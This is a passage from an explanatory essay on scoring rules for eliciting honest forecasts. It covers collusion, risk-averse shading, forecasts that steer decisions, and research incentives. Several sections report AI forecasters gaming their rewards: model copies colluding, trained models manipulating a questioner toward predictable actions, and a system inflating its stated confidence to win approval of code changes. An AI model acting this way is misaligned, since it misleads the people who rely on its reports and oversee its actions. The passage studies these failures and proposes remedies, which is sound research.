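Chun and Shachter prove that under every strictly proper score for a yes-or-no event, two forecasters with different beliefs can guarantee themselves a gain by coordinating their reports. The graph of tangents shows why. Ann's and Ben's honest reports each correspond to a straight line that never rises above the curve G, and the average of the two lines is below the curve. Somewhere between the two beliefs, G has a tangent parallel to the average line. The tangent touches the curve, so it is above the average line,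 and the gap is the same everywhere because the lines are parallel. If both geologists make the report that corresponds to this tangent, their average score rises by the size of the gap, with or without oil. Under the logarithmic score, they should both say 0.62, which gives them a combined sure gain of 0.18.

The forecasters don't have to know that they are cooperating. The operator of a web portal could collect their forecasts, enter the average for each forecaster, and pay each one what their own forecast would have earned. The operator would keep the difference of 0.08 and wouldn't need to know anything about oil.

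The company loses information about how far its geologists disagree. It can't recover their honest reports from the joint one either, because any shared number between about 0.553 and 0.632 would give Ann and Ben a sure gain. If their evidence is conditionally independent and both started at 0.5, their honest reports support a probability of 0.73, but two reports of 0.6 would suggest 0.69. Chun and Shachter note that the joint report is harmless if the company uses the quadratic score and wants only the average of the honest reports, because the joint report is that average.

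Paying forecasters for doing better than their rivals doesn't prevent collusion. A group of some, but not all, of the forecasters can still gain at the others' expense if each member reports the group's average. For example, if two of the three entrants in the contest lottery have beliefs of 0.4 and 0.8, they would raise their combined chance of winning the prize by 1.3 percentage points by both reporting 0.6. Market scoring rules are also vulnerable to collusion, at least when outsiders trade before each member of the group and don't react to the group's reports.

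### Contracts that rule out the sure gain

Chun and Shachter doubted that any strictly proper payment could prevent arbitrage. In 2020, Freeman and colleagues found one that works if nobody may report a probability too close to 0 or 1, though the payments can become enormous. Neyman and Roughgarden removed that restriction in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (2021).

With two forecasters, the questioner can pay each of them her own score minus the other's. Each still does best by reporting honestly, because she can't affect the other's score. The two payments always add up to zero, so the forecasters can't increase their combined payment by cooperating.

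In a larger group, the payment rule must also stop any two members from cooperating against the rest. Under Neyman and Roughgarden's rule for m forecasters, each one receives her quadratic score minus (m − 1)² times the quadratic score of the others' average report. Suppose a third geologist, Carol, says 0.5. When Ann and Ben both switch to 0.6, their own scores rise by 0.08 in total, but their penalties rise by the same amount. This is because the group's total payment depends only on its average report, which hasn't changed.

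A further term depends on the probability that the other forecasters' average gave to the actual outcome. With a suitable multiplier on this term, moving the group's average lowers the group's total payment for at least one outcome. None of these additions depends on the forecaster's own report, so anyone acting alone still does best by reporting honestly.

The contract has practical drawbacks. With ten forecasters, the penalty multiplies the score of the others' average by 81, so a forecaster's payment depends mostly on what other people say. The contract also rules out only gains that are certain. If Ann, Ben and Carol all believe 0.5 but say 1, each expects a payment 0.75 higher than from honesty, but risks a lower one. Neyman and Roughgarden leave open whether any strictly proper payment can rule out gains of this kind.

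### Copies of one AI system

Suppose the company puts its question to several copies of one language model. The copies may act as a group without agreeing to. If the company trains them on their scores, a reward that one copy earns changes the weights they all share, so training reinforces whatever raises their total score.

If the copies have the same evidence and the same belief, scoring each one separately with a proper rule still makes honesty best, because they have no disagreement to average and so gain nothing by acting as a group. Neyman and Roughgarden's contract would be worse here, because three copies that all believe 0.5, like Ann, Ben and Carol, would expect a higher reward if they all said 1.

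Copies of an AI system that have read different documents may hold different beliefs, such as 0.4 and 0.8. If both report the average, 0.6, their total score is sure to rise by 0.08. But they can do better by pooling their evidence if they can communicate, started from the same probabilities and reason alike. If the evidence is conditionally independent and they started at 0.5, they will both come to believe 0.73. They will then expect two reports of 0.73 to score about 0.03 more in total than two reports of 0.6. Both reports are honest, but a company that treats them as separate opinions will count the evidence twice.

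Like people, AI systems from different developers may still disagree after comparing their evidence. If they share their rewards, they can make the same sure gain as Ann and Ben. A service that sends each question to several models and submits their average forecast under each model's name would make the same profit as the web portal, even if nobody meant to mislead the company.

In a contest for the best score, copies of an AI system can gain by misreporting a belief they share. Suppose two copies believe 0.8 and care only that one of them wins. If one says 1 and the other says 0, one of them is certain to get a perfect score. With ten yes-or-no questions, 1,024 copies could cover every possible set of answers, so one would have a perfect record without knowing anything. The contest lottery removes this incentive when there are outside competitors, because the copies' joint chance of winning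 rises with their total score, and they maximize their expected total by all reporting honestly.

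## Risk aversion, outside stakes and effort

The second premise was that a forecaster values each extra point as much as the last and gains nothing else from the report. People often violate both parts of this premise. *A Penny for Your Thoughts* (Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele, 2014), a survey of methods for eliciting beliefs, notes that most laboratory subjects act as if they are *risk-averse*, even over the small sums that experiments usually pay. A risk-averse person will trade a gamble for a sure sum smaller than the gamble's average payoff.

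### How 0.7 becomes 0.6

Suppose the television station pays its weather forecaster the quadratic score in units of $100, and she believes the chance of rain is 0.7. She is so risk-averse that she would take a sure $27 over an even chance of $100. A formula that fits this preference is 1 − e^(−2.2z), where z is the payment in hundreds of dollars. Under this formula, each extra dollar adds less value than the one before.

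| Report | Paid if it rains | Paid if it stays dry | Average, by her belief | Sure sum worth the same to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | $91 | $51 | $79 | $74.96 |
| 0.6 | $84 | $64 | $78 | $77.03 |
| 0.5 | $75 | $75 | $75 | $75.00 |

An honest report of 0.7 earns her the most on average, but she does best to report 0.6, which lowers her average payment by a dollar and narrows the gap between the wet-day and dry-day payments from $40 to $20. Raising the report from 0.6 by one percentage point would add about $0.80 to her payment on a wet day and take about $1.20 from it on a dry one. Someone who valued money linearly would raise it, because the expected gain (0.7 × $0.80 = $0.56) is larger than the expected loss (0.3 × $1.20 = $0.36). But this forecaster has less money on a dry day, so a dollar is worth about 1.55 times as much to her then as on a wet day, and the gain and loss cancel.

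Liu and Saona (2026) give a similar example in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*. They cite a general result by Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller, who found that risk-averse forecasters tend to shade their reports towards equal probabilities. The station therefore can't tell whether a report of 0.6 is the forecaster's honest probability or a shaded one.

### Small payments

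The same forecaster would say 0.52 with a maximum payment of $1,000, 0.68 with a maximum of $10, and 0.70 with a maximum of $1, to two decimal places. Her valuation of money is almost a straight line over a small enough range. Frank Ramsey suggested small stakes for this reason in 1926, and Healy lists them as the first of two remedies that Savage offered in 1971.

But small payments also give the expert little reason to think carefully. If careful thought would lead her to 0.7 and her first guess is 0.6, reporting the guess costs her 1% of the maximum payment, which is $10 if the maximum is $1,000 and one cent if it is $1. The questioner can raise the payment to get more effort, but that also gives the expert a reason to distort her answer.

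Small payments may not remove the distortion. If she values each payment in isolation, at its square root, she will say 0.65 whether the maximum is $1 or $1,000. Schlag and colleagues describe a proof by Armantier and Treich that smaller payments reduce the bias only when people's aversion to risk, relative to the amount at stake, rises with that amount. Armantier and Treich's subjects behaved that way, and their bias was significantly smaller when payments were low.

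### A stake in the weather

Suppose the forecaster also owns a market stall. She will have $400 if tomorrow is dry and $100 if it rains, plus a small payment set by the quadratic score.

If she values money linearly, the stall adds the same expected $190 whatever she reports, so 0.7 is still her best report. But suppose she values her total wealth at its square root. An extra dollar is then worth twice as much to her when she has $100 as when she has $400, so she gives double weight to what the score pays on a wet day. Her odds of rain are 7 to 3, but she reports as if they were 14 to 3, a probability of 0.82. Exaggerating insures her against rain. Shrinking the score's payment doesn't help, because the distortion comes from the stall.

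Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler analysed such stakes in 1988 (reprinted as *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999). They studied scoring rules, a method based on lotteries, and a method based on the price a person would pay for a ticket on the event. If the expert values money linearly, all three elicit the expert's belief, whatever the outside stakes. If not, outside stakes can distort the answer under all three.

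Risk aversion and outside stakes can distort reports especially badly when a market is in equilibrium. Suppose a risk-averse forecaster can already bet on rain at market odds. She will bet until she no longer gains from a further small bet on either side. If a questioner then offers her a small payment based on a proper scoring rule, her best report is the market's probability, whatever she believes.

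In the laboratory, people hedge when the chance to do so is easy to see. Armantier and Treich asked subjects for the probabilities of events that depended on two dice, and let some of them bet on the same events. Those who could bet put more money on the most likely events and reported lower probabilities for them than subjects who could not bet. Blanco and colleagues found that a sizable number of people hedged in a simple coordination game, but not in a more complicated prisoner's dilemma. Experimenters can remove the opportunity to hedge by choosing at random whether to pay for the report or the bet, but they can't do this with stakes outside the experiment, such as a weather forecaster's stall.

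### Hedging across questions

The festival forecaster who believed 0.7 for Saturday and 0.7 for Sunday cared only about her average total, so dependence between the events had no effect on her. A risk-averse forecaster also cares how much the total varies. Suppose the organizer pays up to $100 for each day, and the forecaster now has the attitude to risk from the table above.

If she thinks the days are independent, she says 0.60 for each, as she would for a single day. If she thinks they will always match, both scores will be good or both will be bad, as if she had one question worth $200, and she says 0.57. If she is sure that at least one day will be wet, the two scores can't both be bad, so she faces less risk and says 0.63. Her belief about each day is the same in all three cases. The organizer can remove these differences by paying for only one day, chosen at random after she has answered.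 She will then say 0.60 in every case, which is still shaded.

### Correcting for risk aversion

If the questioner knows exactly how the forecaster values money, the questioner can make honesty the forecaster's best strategy again by choosing payments whose *value to her* follows the quadratic score. For a report of 0.7, this forecaster should get about $75 if it rains and $27 if it doesn't, because those sums are worth 0.91 and 0.51 to her on a scale where $0 is worth 0 and $100 is worth 1. Liu and Saona show that, for exponential valuations like hers, every proper payment comes from a version of Savage's tangent construction.

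A questioner who doesn't know a forecaster's attitude to risk can learn very little by paying her fixed sums of money. Liu and Saona work out which payments make honesty the forecaster's best choice at every degree of this kind of risk aversion. Except for reports of complete certainty, the payment must either be independent of her report or be one fixed sum if the outcome she called likelier happens and a smaller fixed sum if it doesn't. The questioner then learns at most whether the forecaster's probability is above or below one half.

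Schlag and colleagues describe a method, proposed by Offerman and colleagues in 2009, that leaves the payment unchanged and corrects the report. The experimenter first asks people about events with known probabilities, such as throws of two ten-sided dice, and records their reports. If our forecaster says 0.6 for a dice event with probability 0.7, the experimenter later reads her 0.6 for rain as 0.7. The method needs no theory of why her reports differ from her beliefs, but it takes many extra questions. It also fails if she gives the same answer for several known probabilities. Many of the subjects said 0.5 for a range of middling probabilities, so a report of 0.5 from them could mean any of these.

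### Paying with chances of a prize

Savage's second remedy, on Healy's list, was to pay in probabilities. The score becomes the forecaster's chance of winning a fixed prize, say $8. If she reports 0.7, she has a 91% chance of the prize if it rains and a 51% chance if it doesn't. She ends up with either $8 or nothing, so it doesn't matter how she values the amounts in between. She wants the highest overall chance of winning, and honest reporting again gives her that.

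Schlag and colleagues report that Savage credited the idea to Cedric Smith, who had said in 1961 that he adapted it from Savage. *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (Hossain and Okui, 2009; published in 2013) gave it a simple form. The experimenter draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the forecaster wins the larger prize if her squared error is below that number. If she reports a 0.7 chance of rain and it rains, her squared error is 0.09, so she has a 91% chance of winning the larger prize. The method needs a score with a lowest and a highest value, which rules out the logarithmic score.

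She must still combine her own probability of rain with the stated chances of winning, and Healy calls the general evidence that people do this "pretty negative", though better for scoring rules. Another method avoids that step. According to *Explaining the BDM*, David Grether first proposed it in 1981 and Edi Karni studied it formally in 2009, though Schlag and colleagues trace a version to 1973.

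Healy presents it as a list of 100 choices. On every row, option A pays $8 if it rains. Option B has a 1% chance of paying $8 on the first row, 2% on the second, and so on. The forecaster's report decides where she switches from A to B, and the experimenter then picks one row at random and gives her the option she chose there. If she believes 0.7 but says 0.6, she gets B on rows 61 to 70, where its chance of paying is no higher than the 70% she gives to rain, and she gains nothing on the other rows. She only has to prefer the better option on each row to see that honesty is best. The same comparison, between the rain ticket and the urn, defined her personal probability.

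Neither method protects against outside stakes. An extra $8 is worth more to the stall owner on a wet day than on a dry one, so she will overstate the chance of rain under either method.

### What people do when they see the incentives

Early experiments found that the binarized score worked better than the ordinary quadratic score, and it soon became the preferred method in experimental economics. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, asked whether people who understand the score's incentives report more honestly.

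In one experiment, students at the University of Pittsburgh read the chance that a computer would select a red urn rather than a blue one, for instance 3 in 10, and then had to state the probability that the urn was red. The honest answer was the number they had just read. Each student did this ten times, with an $8 prize at stake. All the groups heard that an accurate answer would give them the best chance of winning. One group also saw their exact chances of winning with a red urn and with a blue one as they moved a slider. A second group had the same information and a calculator that combined the two chances. A third group saw no numbers about the incentives.

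| Group | False reports, all questions | False reports when the stated chance wasn't 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the chances of winning | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| Saw them and had a calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| Saw no numbers | 21.7% | 20.3% |

In the group that saw the chances, 85% of students gave at least one false answer, and more than half of the false answers in the last column lay between the stated chance and 50%. The group without numbers showed no such tendency toward 50%. Another group learned about the incentives from feedback after each round, and its rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

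Risk aversion shouldn't matter under this score, and the students' measured attitudes to risk did not predict who misreported. Danz and colleagues point to the trade-off the students saw on the screen. When the stated chance of red is 80%, moving the report from 0.8 to 0.7 lowers the chance of winning from 96% to 91% if the urn is red, and raises it from 36% to 51% if the urn is blue. That trade looks attractive, and it lowers the overall chance of winning by only one percentage point. Several students wrote that they stayed near 50% because it guaranteed a 75% chance of the prize. The calculator seems to have helped, though the overall fall in false reports was not statistically significant.

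Earlier researchers had attributed the same shift towards the middle under the ordinary quadratic score to risk aversion. These results suggest that part of it had another cause. They also suggest that assuring people that honesty pays did more to make them honest than the payments themselves, as in the studies of the truth serum.

Danz and colleagues found similar patterns when students had to update their answers after seeing balls drawn from the urn, which requires forming a belief rather than repeating a number. The distortion can also change a study's conclusions. The researchers twice repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition. Without numbers about the incentives, men were more overconfident than women, which helped explain why more men chose to compete. The gap in reported confidence disappeared when participants were given the numbers. Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa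 reanalysed the original data in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* and confirmed the pull towards the centre, though they ran no new experiment.

For easy questions, simply asking people for their beliefs may work as well as paying them for accuracy. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* summarizes a comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, who tested the binarized score and a method like Karni's against unpaid questions. They found that the theoretical advantages of the paid methods did not always produce better data.

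### Paying for research

Incentives matter more when the forecaster has to work for her answer. Proper scores that all elicit the same report can still differ in how strongly they encourage her to gather information first. Savage's example of a share in a business suggests choosing a score that most rewards work on whatever the questioner most wants to know.

Suppose the oil company will pay Ann between $0 and $100. She values money linearly, starts with a 0.5 probability of oil, and can run her 80% accurate test at her own expense. Under the quadratic score, the test raises her expected payment by $9, so she will spend up to that much on it. The company could instead pay her $100 if her report is on the correct side of one half (above if there is oil, below if there isn't) and nothing otherwise. The test would then raise her expected payment from $50 to $80, so she would spend up to $30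 on it. This rule gives her more reason to do research, but the company learns only whether she thinks oil is more likely than not.

The second payment encourages her to run the test only if the result could move her probability across the threshold. If only one site in ten has oil, a positive test raises her probability to 0.31 and a negative one lowers it to 0.03. Both are below one half, so the second payment gives her no reason to run the test, and under the quadratic score the test raises her expected payment by only about $1.50. The company does better to set the threshold at 0.1, her starting probability. It can pay $100 if she reports a higher probability and there is oil, and $11.11 if she reports a lower one and there is none. She expects $10 from either answer without the test and $16 with it, so she will spend up to $6 on the test.

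Liu and Saona credit Li and colleagues with the general result that, when payments have fixed limits and the forecaster is indifferent to risk, a V-shaped convex curve with its point at the forecaster's starting probability gives the strongest incentive to do a given piece of research. For a questioner who instead wants the most precise estimate of an amount, Wu (2026) finds that the best plan is to pay the whole budget for a report that is close enough and nothing for any other.

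Liu and Saona extend the V to risk-averse forecasters when the questioner knows their attitude to risk. Risk aversion can make research more or less attractive. In one of their examples, an assessment moves the forecaster's probability from 0.5 to 0.75 if it is favourable and to 0.25 if it is unfavourable, and the questioner pays 1 for naming the right side. A forecaster who values money linearly will pay up to 0.25 for the assessment, a moderately risk-averse one up to 0.263, and an extremely risk-averse one almost nothing.

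They also find that payment plans which motivate a risk-neutral forecaster equally well can motivate a risk-averse one very differently. Suppose Ann is as risk-averse as in the weather example, and one site in ten has oil. The threshold plan, adjusted so that she still answers honestly, pays $100 for a high report if there is oil and about $5 for a low report if there is none. Under this plan, she will spend less than $3 on the test. Liu and Saona's best plan pays $100 for a low report if there is no oil and nothing if there is. For a high report, it pays $100 if there is oil and $71 if there is none. Under this plan, she will spend up to $14 on the test, because without it she would report low and have a one-in-ten chance of getting nothing instead of $100.

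The better plan is also far more expensive. Liu and Saona limit the largest payment but not the average. If Ann runs the test, the company pays her an average of about $93 per site under their plan and about $11 under the other.

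## When the report decides what is done

The fourth premise was that a report affects neither the event nor whether anyone observes it. The second half can fail when the questioner acts on the forecast. In the earlier examples, the oil company was going to drill whatever Ann and Ben said. But a company usually asks its geologist to help it decide whether to drill. If she says oil is unlikely, the company doesn't drill, and nobody finds out whether the site has oil.

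Savage raised this problem in his 1971 paper, in a passage that Sono quotes. If the company will drill regardless of the geologist's opinion, it can use any proper score, for instance by offering her shares in the well at various prices. But if her opinion helps the company decide whether to drill, her advice may be the reason it doesn't, and then nobody can test her opinion. Savage wrote that this "seems to be an insurmountable obstacle" in many situations where people want an opinion to help them decide. His other examples were an operation that no surgeon attempted, a product that no firm marketed and a student whom no college admitted.

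If the company pays only for forecasts it tests, the geologist has a reason to lie. Suppose the company drills if she reports at least 0.3, pays her the quadratic score if it drills, and pays nothing if it doesn't. If she believes the probability is 0.1 and reports 0.1, she gets nothing. If she reports 0.3, the company drills a well that she thinks is probably dry, and her expected payment is 0.87.

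A flat fee for advice against drilling doesn't solve the problem. A geologist who is certain the site is dry would get 0.91 by saying 0.3, so the fee must be at least 0.91 to keep her honest. But a geologist whose belief is 0.7 expects only 0.79 from an honest report, so she would say 0.2 and collect the fee. So would anyone else whose belief is between 0.3 and 0.9.

Savage's solution was to give the geologist a share in the business, because the company always learns its own profit, even if it never learns what was under the ground. With the 1% share from the earlier example, a geologist whose probability is 0.1 gets $10,000 if she reports it, since the company sells its lease. If she reports 0.7 instead, the company drills and she expects to lose $10,000.

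Savage conceded that if a business has other uncertainties and its managers do more than apply a formula, the share no longer gives her an explicit scoring rule. He thought an implicit rule would be just as effective in principle.

### Two projects and one forecaster

The problem is worse when the questioner has several options, because the forecaster can then choose which of her forecasts is tested. Othman and Sandholm analysed this case in 2010. Suppose a forecaster believes that project A has a 0.6 chance of success and project B a 0.1 chance. The questioner carries out the project with the higher stated probability and pays the quadratic score for that project alone.

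If the forecaster is honest, the questioner picks A, and she expects a score of 0.76. If she says 0.05 for A and 0.1 for B, the questioner picks B, and she expects 0.91. Her figure for B is honest, but nobody will test her false figure for A. She prefers B because its failure is easier to predict than A's success. The questioner gets a 10% chance of success instead of 60%.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives a medical example. A type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. A hospital asks for both figures but scores only the forecast for the option it chooses. Under the quadratic score, an honest forecast has an expected score of 0.91 for untreated patients and 0.84 for treated ones. A forecaster who cares only about the score therefore does best to claim that extra care would make death more likely, so that the hospital withholds it.

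Markets have the same weakness. In 1999 Hanson proposed *decision markets*, which have one market for each option and cancel all the trades except those on the option chosen. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The markets give solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If she corrects only the solar figure, the company chooses wind, cancels the solar market and pays her nothing. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and she expects to earn about 0.11 for her correction.

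Othman and Sandholm proved that no *symmetric* score prevents this if there is one forecaster and the questioner always takes the option that looks best. A symmetric score rewards a correct prediction of failure as much as a correct prediction of success.

They also found an asymmetric score that works better. Chen and Kash give its formula, which amounts to the quadratic score minus one point if the chosen project fails. The forecaster then expects 0.76 − 0.4 = 0.36 if the questioner picks A and 0.91 − 0.9 = 0.01 if the questioner picks B. She now wants the better project to go ahead, and she gets her highest expected score by stating its probability of success honestly.

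But she can still say anything below 0.6 about B without changing her payment. Chen and Kash's results imply that no score can give her a strict reason to be honest about B if the questioner always picks the project with the higher figure. The asymmetric score also requires the questioner to say which outcome is better. If a project can end in more than two ways, the questioner must put a value on each outcome.

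This score doesn't prevent manipulation in decision markets. Suppose the market shows 0.6 for A and 0.1 for B, and a trader thinks B's real chance is 0.55. If she changes B's figure to 0.55, the questioner still picks A and she earns nothing. If she changes it to 0.61, the questioner picks B, and she expects to gain about 0.2. A later trader who shares her beliefs earns nothing by correcting the figure, so the market can get stuck on the wrong project. Othman and Sandholm found that every score for this decision rule allows some manipulation like this.

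### Giving every project a chance

In Chen and Kash's repair, the questioner chooses partly at random, so that every project always has some chance of going ahead and any of the forecasts could be tested. In the simplest version, the questioner then divides the score for the chosen project by the chance that project had of being chosen.

Suppose the questioner picks the project with the higher figure 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. An honest forecaster expects

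0.9 × (0.76 / 0.9) + 0.1 × (0.91 / 0.1) = 0.76 + 0.91 = 1.67.

The chances cancel, so she expects the same total as if the questioner had carried out both projects and scored both forecasts. If she says 0.05 for A, the two projects swap chances, but the chances cancel again. Only her expected score for A changes. It falls by the square of her error, which lowers her expected total to 1.37. She no longer gains by steering the choice, and she expects a strictly higher total if she is honest about both projects.

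This means the questioner sometimes chooses the worse project, so the overall chance of success is 0.55 instead of the 0.6 from always picking A. Giving B only a 1% chance raises the figure to 0.595, but the questioner must then multiply the score by 100 whenever B is chosen. A forecaster who dislikes risk may dislike being paid this way. Chen and colleagues prove that if every forecast is to be strictly honest, the questioner must choose partly at random and so can't always take the best option, whether consulting one forecaster or running a market.

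The arithmetic is like that of the expert who checks one program in a hundred, but here the questioner has to carry out a project to check its forecast. That may be acceptable for a website that tries two layouts on thousands of visitors, but a hospital can't withhold care from one patient in a hundred to keep its forecaster honest. Hudson objects that people often can't commit to taking a really bad option, and may not know the exact chance they give each option. Training an AI forecaster with very small chances also takes very large amounts of data, because the system rarely sees the result of an unlikely choice.

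In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) put simulated learning agents with different information into a decision market. The best option depended on the circumstances, and only the chosen option's result became known. Wang and Pfeiffer report that scores of this kind let the agents learn to solve the task.

### Asking for a recommendation

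A questioner who only wants to make the right choice can ask the forecaster to recommend an option and score her on how it turns out. If the forecaster gets one point when the recommended project succeeds and nothing when it fails, she recommends A, because she expects 0.6 points from recommending A and 0.1 from recommending B. The questioner can always follow her recommendation and never has to choose at random.

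Chen and colleagues show that a payment can elicit the questioner's favourite option exactly when a convex function of the probabilities can represent the questioner's preferences. Anyone who wants the highest average profit meets this condition, but a sports league that wants to broadcast its most evenly matched game does not. A forecaster's highest expected payment is always a convex function of her belief, so it can't be higher for an even match than for both a certain win and a certain defeat.

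Oesterheld and Conitzer studied a similar arrangement in 2020. According to Hudson, their expert chooses the action and receives a reward proportional to the result's value to the questioner. This is close to Savage's share in the business, and it also requires the questioner to be able to measure everything that matters about the result.

When the decision is whether to drill a well, a company's profit may be a good enough measure of the outcome. Hudson argues that in many settings people can't write down the value of every outcome, and that this is a central difficulty in getting AI systems to do what people want. The reward can also fail if the outcome changes what the questioner values or the questioner's ability to report it. For example, if an AI adviser is rewarded according to the satisfaction a patient reports after treatment, a treatment that impairs the patient's judgement could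 earn it a high reward. The questioner also receives only a recommendation, without the probabilities, which might have been useful for other purposes.

### Two forecasters in competition

Hudson's own solution uses at least two forecasters and a symmetric score. With two, each receives her own score minus the other's, as in the contract that stops two forecasters from gaining by cooperating. Here, only the forecasts for the chosen project are scored. Such payments are called *zero-sum* because they always add up to zero. In the simplest version, the questioner judges each project by the more favourable of its two forecasts and carries out the project that looks best.

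Suppose both forecasters know that A has a 0.6 chance and B has a 0.1 chance. If both say 0.05 for A, the questioner picks B, and both get nothing, because B is easier to predict and this raises their scores equally. If one of them honestly says 0.6 for A, the questioner switches to A, and that forecaster expects to beat the other by 0.30. If one forecaster is honest and the other exaggerates B's chance to 0.7, the questioner picks B, and the honest forecaster expects to win by 0.36.

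Hudson proves that honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium, and that in every equilibrium the questioner takes the best option and gets an honest forecast for it. No other symmetric score guarantees this for all preferences the questioner might have. Hudson concludes that a developer is unlikely to give AI forecasters these incentives by accident.

Forecasters can still somewhat misstate the figures for options the questioner doesn't take. A questioner who wants honest figures for several options can choose among those options at random. Unlike Chen and Kash's repair, this doesn't require giving disastrous options any chance of being chosen. The questioner can also narrow a long list by repeatedly splitting it in half and asking which half contains the better option. Ten such comparisons reduce 1,024 options to one.

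The proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Suppose instead that Ben sincerely believes B has a 0.1 chance, while Ann has evidence that the chance is 0.55. If both are honest, the questioner picks A, and neither earns anything because they agree about A. If Ann says 0.61 for B, the questioner picks B, and she expects to beat Ben by about 0.2. She steers the questioner to the worse project because she knows more about it than Ben does. Hudson names differences in information as a subject for further work.

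The forecasters must also care about their own scores. If they share their earnings, neither has any reason to be honest.

Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. Another network, with random settings, determined the true probabilities. A simulated questioner had random preferences and usually chose the actions that looked best given the forecasts. Hudson trained the forecasting models on the logarithmic score and deliberately let the training account for how each forecast changed the questioner's choice.

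Models trained on the plain score learned to manipulate the questioner. They became the most accurate about the chosen action because they steered the questioner towards predictable actions. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the questioner's results stopped improving.

Hudson compared them with models trained in two zero-sum ways. In one, a model competed against a fixed copy of its own forecast. In the other, randomly switching off parts of the model produced two slightly different forecasts, which competed with each other. Models trained either way kept improving on both measures of accuracy, and the questioner got significantly better results.

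In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate and tried to train them to stop. Competition against an identical copy worked about as well as removing the model's influence on the choice during training. Competition between two different forecasts reduced manipulation faster and further than removing the influence did. Hudson guesses that small differences help because the more accurate forecast then gains when the questioner picks the action the forecasts disagree about. The results held up when Hudson varied the score and the way the questioner combined the forecasts, but the models were tiny, and large language models may not behave the same way.

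### Confidence that wins permission

In all these cases, the forecaster cared about the decision only because it affected which forecast was scored. A forecaster may also want a particular decision for its own sake. In 2012 Boutilier analysed an expert of this kind, whose payoff is a proper score plus whatever the resulting decision is worth to the expert.

Suppose an organizer will move a concert indoors if the forecaster gives rain a chance of at least 0.5. The forecaster believes the chance is 0.7 but wants the concert outdoors, which is worth 0.1 to her in units of the score. Reporting 0.49 keeps the concert outdoors and lowers her expected score by only 0.04, so she reports 0.49. Boutilier proposes compensating the expert when the decision is one she likes less. If the organizer adds 0.1 to her score whenever the concert moves indoors, she no longer cares where it takes place, and her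 best report is again 0.7.

An AI system can be in the same position when its stated confidence determines whether it may act. In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) study this case without compensation. They assume someone else has already fixed the score, so the questioner controls only the rule for granting permission.

For example, suppose an AI system proposes changes to a company's software and reports the probability that each will work. A change that works saves the engineers two hours, and one that fails wastes three. They break even when the probability is 0.6, since 0.6 × 2 = 0.4 × 3. They want to approve a change if and only if the system's actual estimate is at least 0.6. The system receives the quadratic score for its forecast, plus the equivalent of 0.04 points whenever the engineers approve a change.

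If the engineers approve every report of 0.6 or more, a system whose estimate is 0.5 will report 0.6. The exaggeration lowers its expected score by 0.01 but gains an approval worth 0.04. The system will report 0.6 for every estimate between 0.4 and 0.6, so the engineers will approve many changes they should refuse.

The engineers can correct for this by raising the bar to 0.8. A system that believes 0.6 loses 0.2² = 0.04 by claiming 0.8, which equals the value of approval. A less confident system would lose more than it gained, so it reports honestly and is refused. A system that believes 0.7 loses only 0.01 by claiming 0.8, so it exaggerates and is approved.

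| The system's belief | What it reports if the bar is 0.6 | What it reports if the bar is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 (refused) | 0.3 (refused) |
| 0.5 | 0.6 (approved) | 0.5 (refused) |
| 0.7 | 0.7 (approved) | 0.8 (approved) |
| 0.9 | 0.9 (approved) | 0.9 (approved) |

With the higher bar, the engineers approve exactly the changes they would approve if they could see the system's beliefs. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that a bar of this kind works for every strictly proper score, as long as approval isn't worth too much to the system. The right bar doesn't depend on how often the system has high or low confidence.

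But the reports are no longer all honest. The engineers never see a report between 0.6 and 0.8, and from a report of exactly 0.8 they can infer only that the system's belief is somewhere in that range. If the beliefs are spread evenly across the range, about 70% of the changes reported at 0.8 will work. Engineers who mistook this for ordinary overconfidence might raise the threshold to 0.9, but they would then reject all the worthwhile changes that the system gives a chance between 0.6 and 0.7.

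### Why the engineers can't have both

The engineers could keep the reports informative by making the chance of approval rise linearly with the reported probability. If a report of r is approved with probability r, the system adds 0.02 to nearly every forecast, and the engineers can subtract it. But they would then approve almost a third of the changes that the system gives a 0.3 chance, and refuse many good ones. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that the best rule for the questioner is never linear, unless approval is worth too much for any bar to work. A nonlinear rule gives the system a reason to misreport some of its beliefs, so the questioner's best policy causes the distortion.

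The approval rule can be gradual, as long as it is steep enough. The engineers could raise the chance of approval steadily from zero at a report of 0.7 to certainty at 0.8, and the same changes would go through. In this example, each extra percentage point of stated confidence just below the bar must add at least ten points to the chance of approval. A slightly gentler slope does little harm, because the loss grows with the cube of the shortfall.

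If the engineers could deduct 0.04 points from the system's score for each approval, the system would have no reason to exaggerate, and they could move the bar back to 0.6. Boutilier's compensation uses the same idea. The reports would then be honest, but Lovén and Tarkoma show that the engineers' decisions would be no better than with the higher bar.

### How much the system wants approval

The bar works only if approval is worth no more than 0.16 to the system. At that value, the engineers have to set the bar at 1, because a system whose belief is 0.6 loses 0.4² = 0.16 in expected score by claiming certainty. If approval is worth 0.25, every system whose belief is at least 0.5 will claim certainty, so no bar can separate the good changes from the bad ones. The engineers would have to give the score more weight relative to approval. The logarithmic score has no such limit, because a false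 claim of certainty brings an infinite penalty. But the bar can be very high, such as about 0.98 when approval is worth 1 point.

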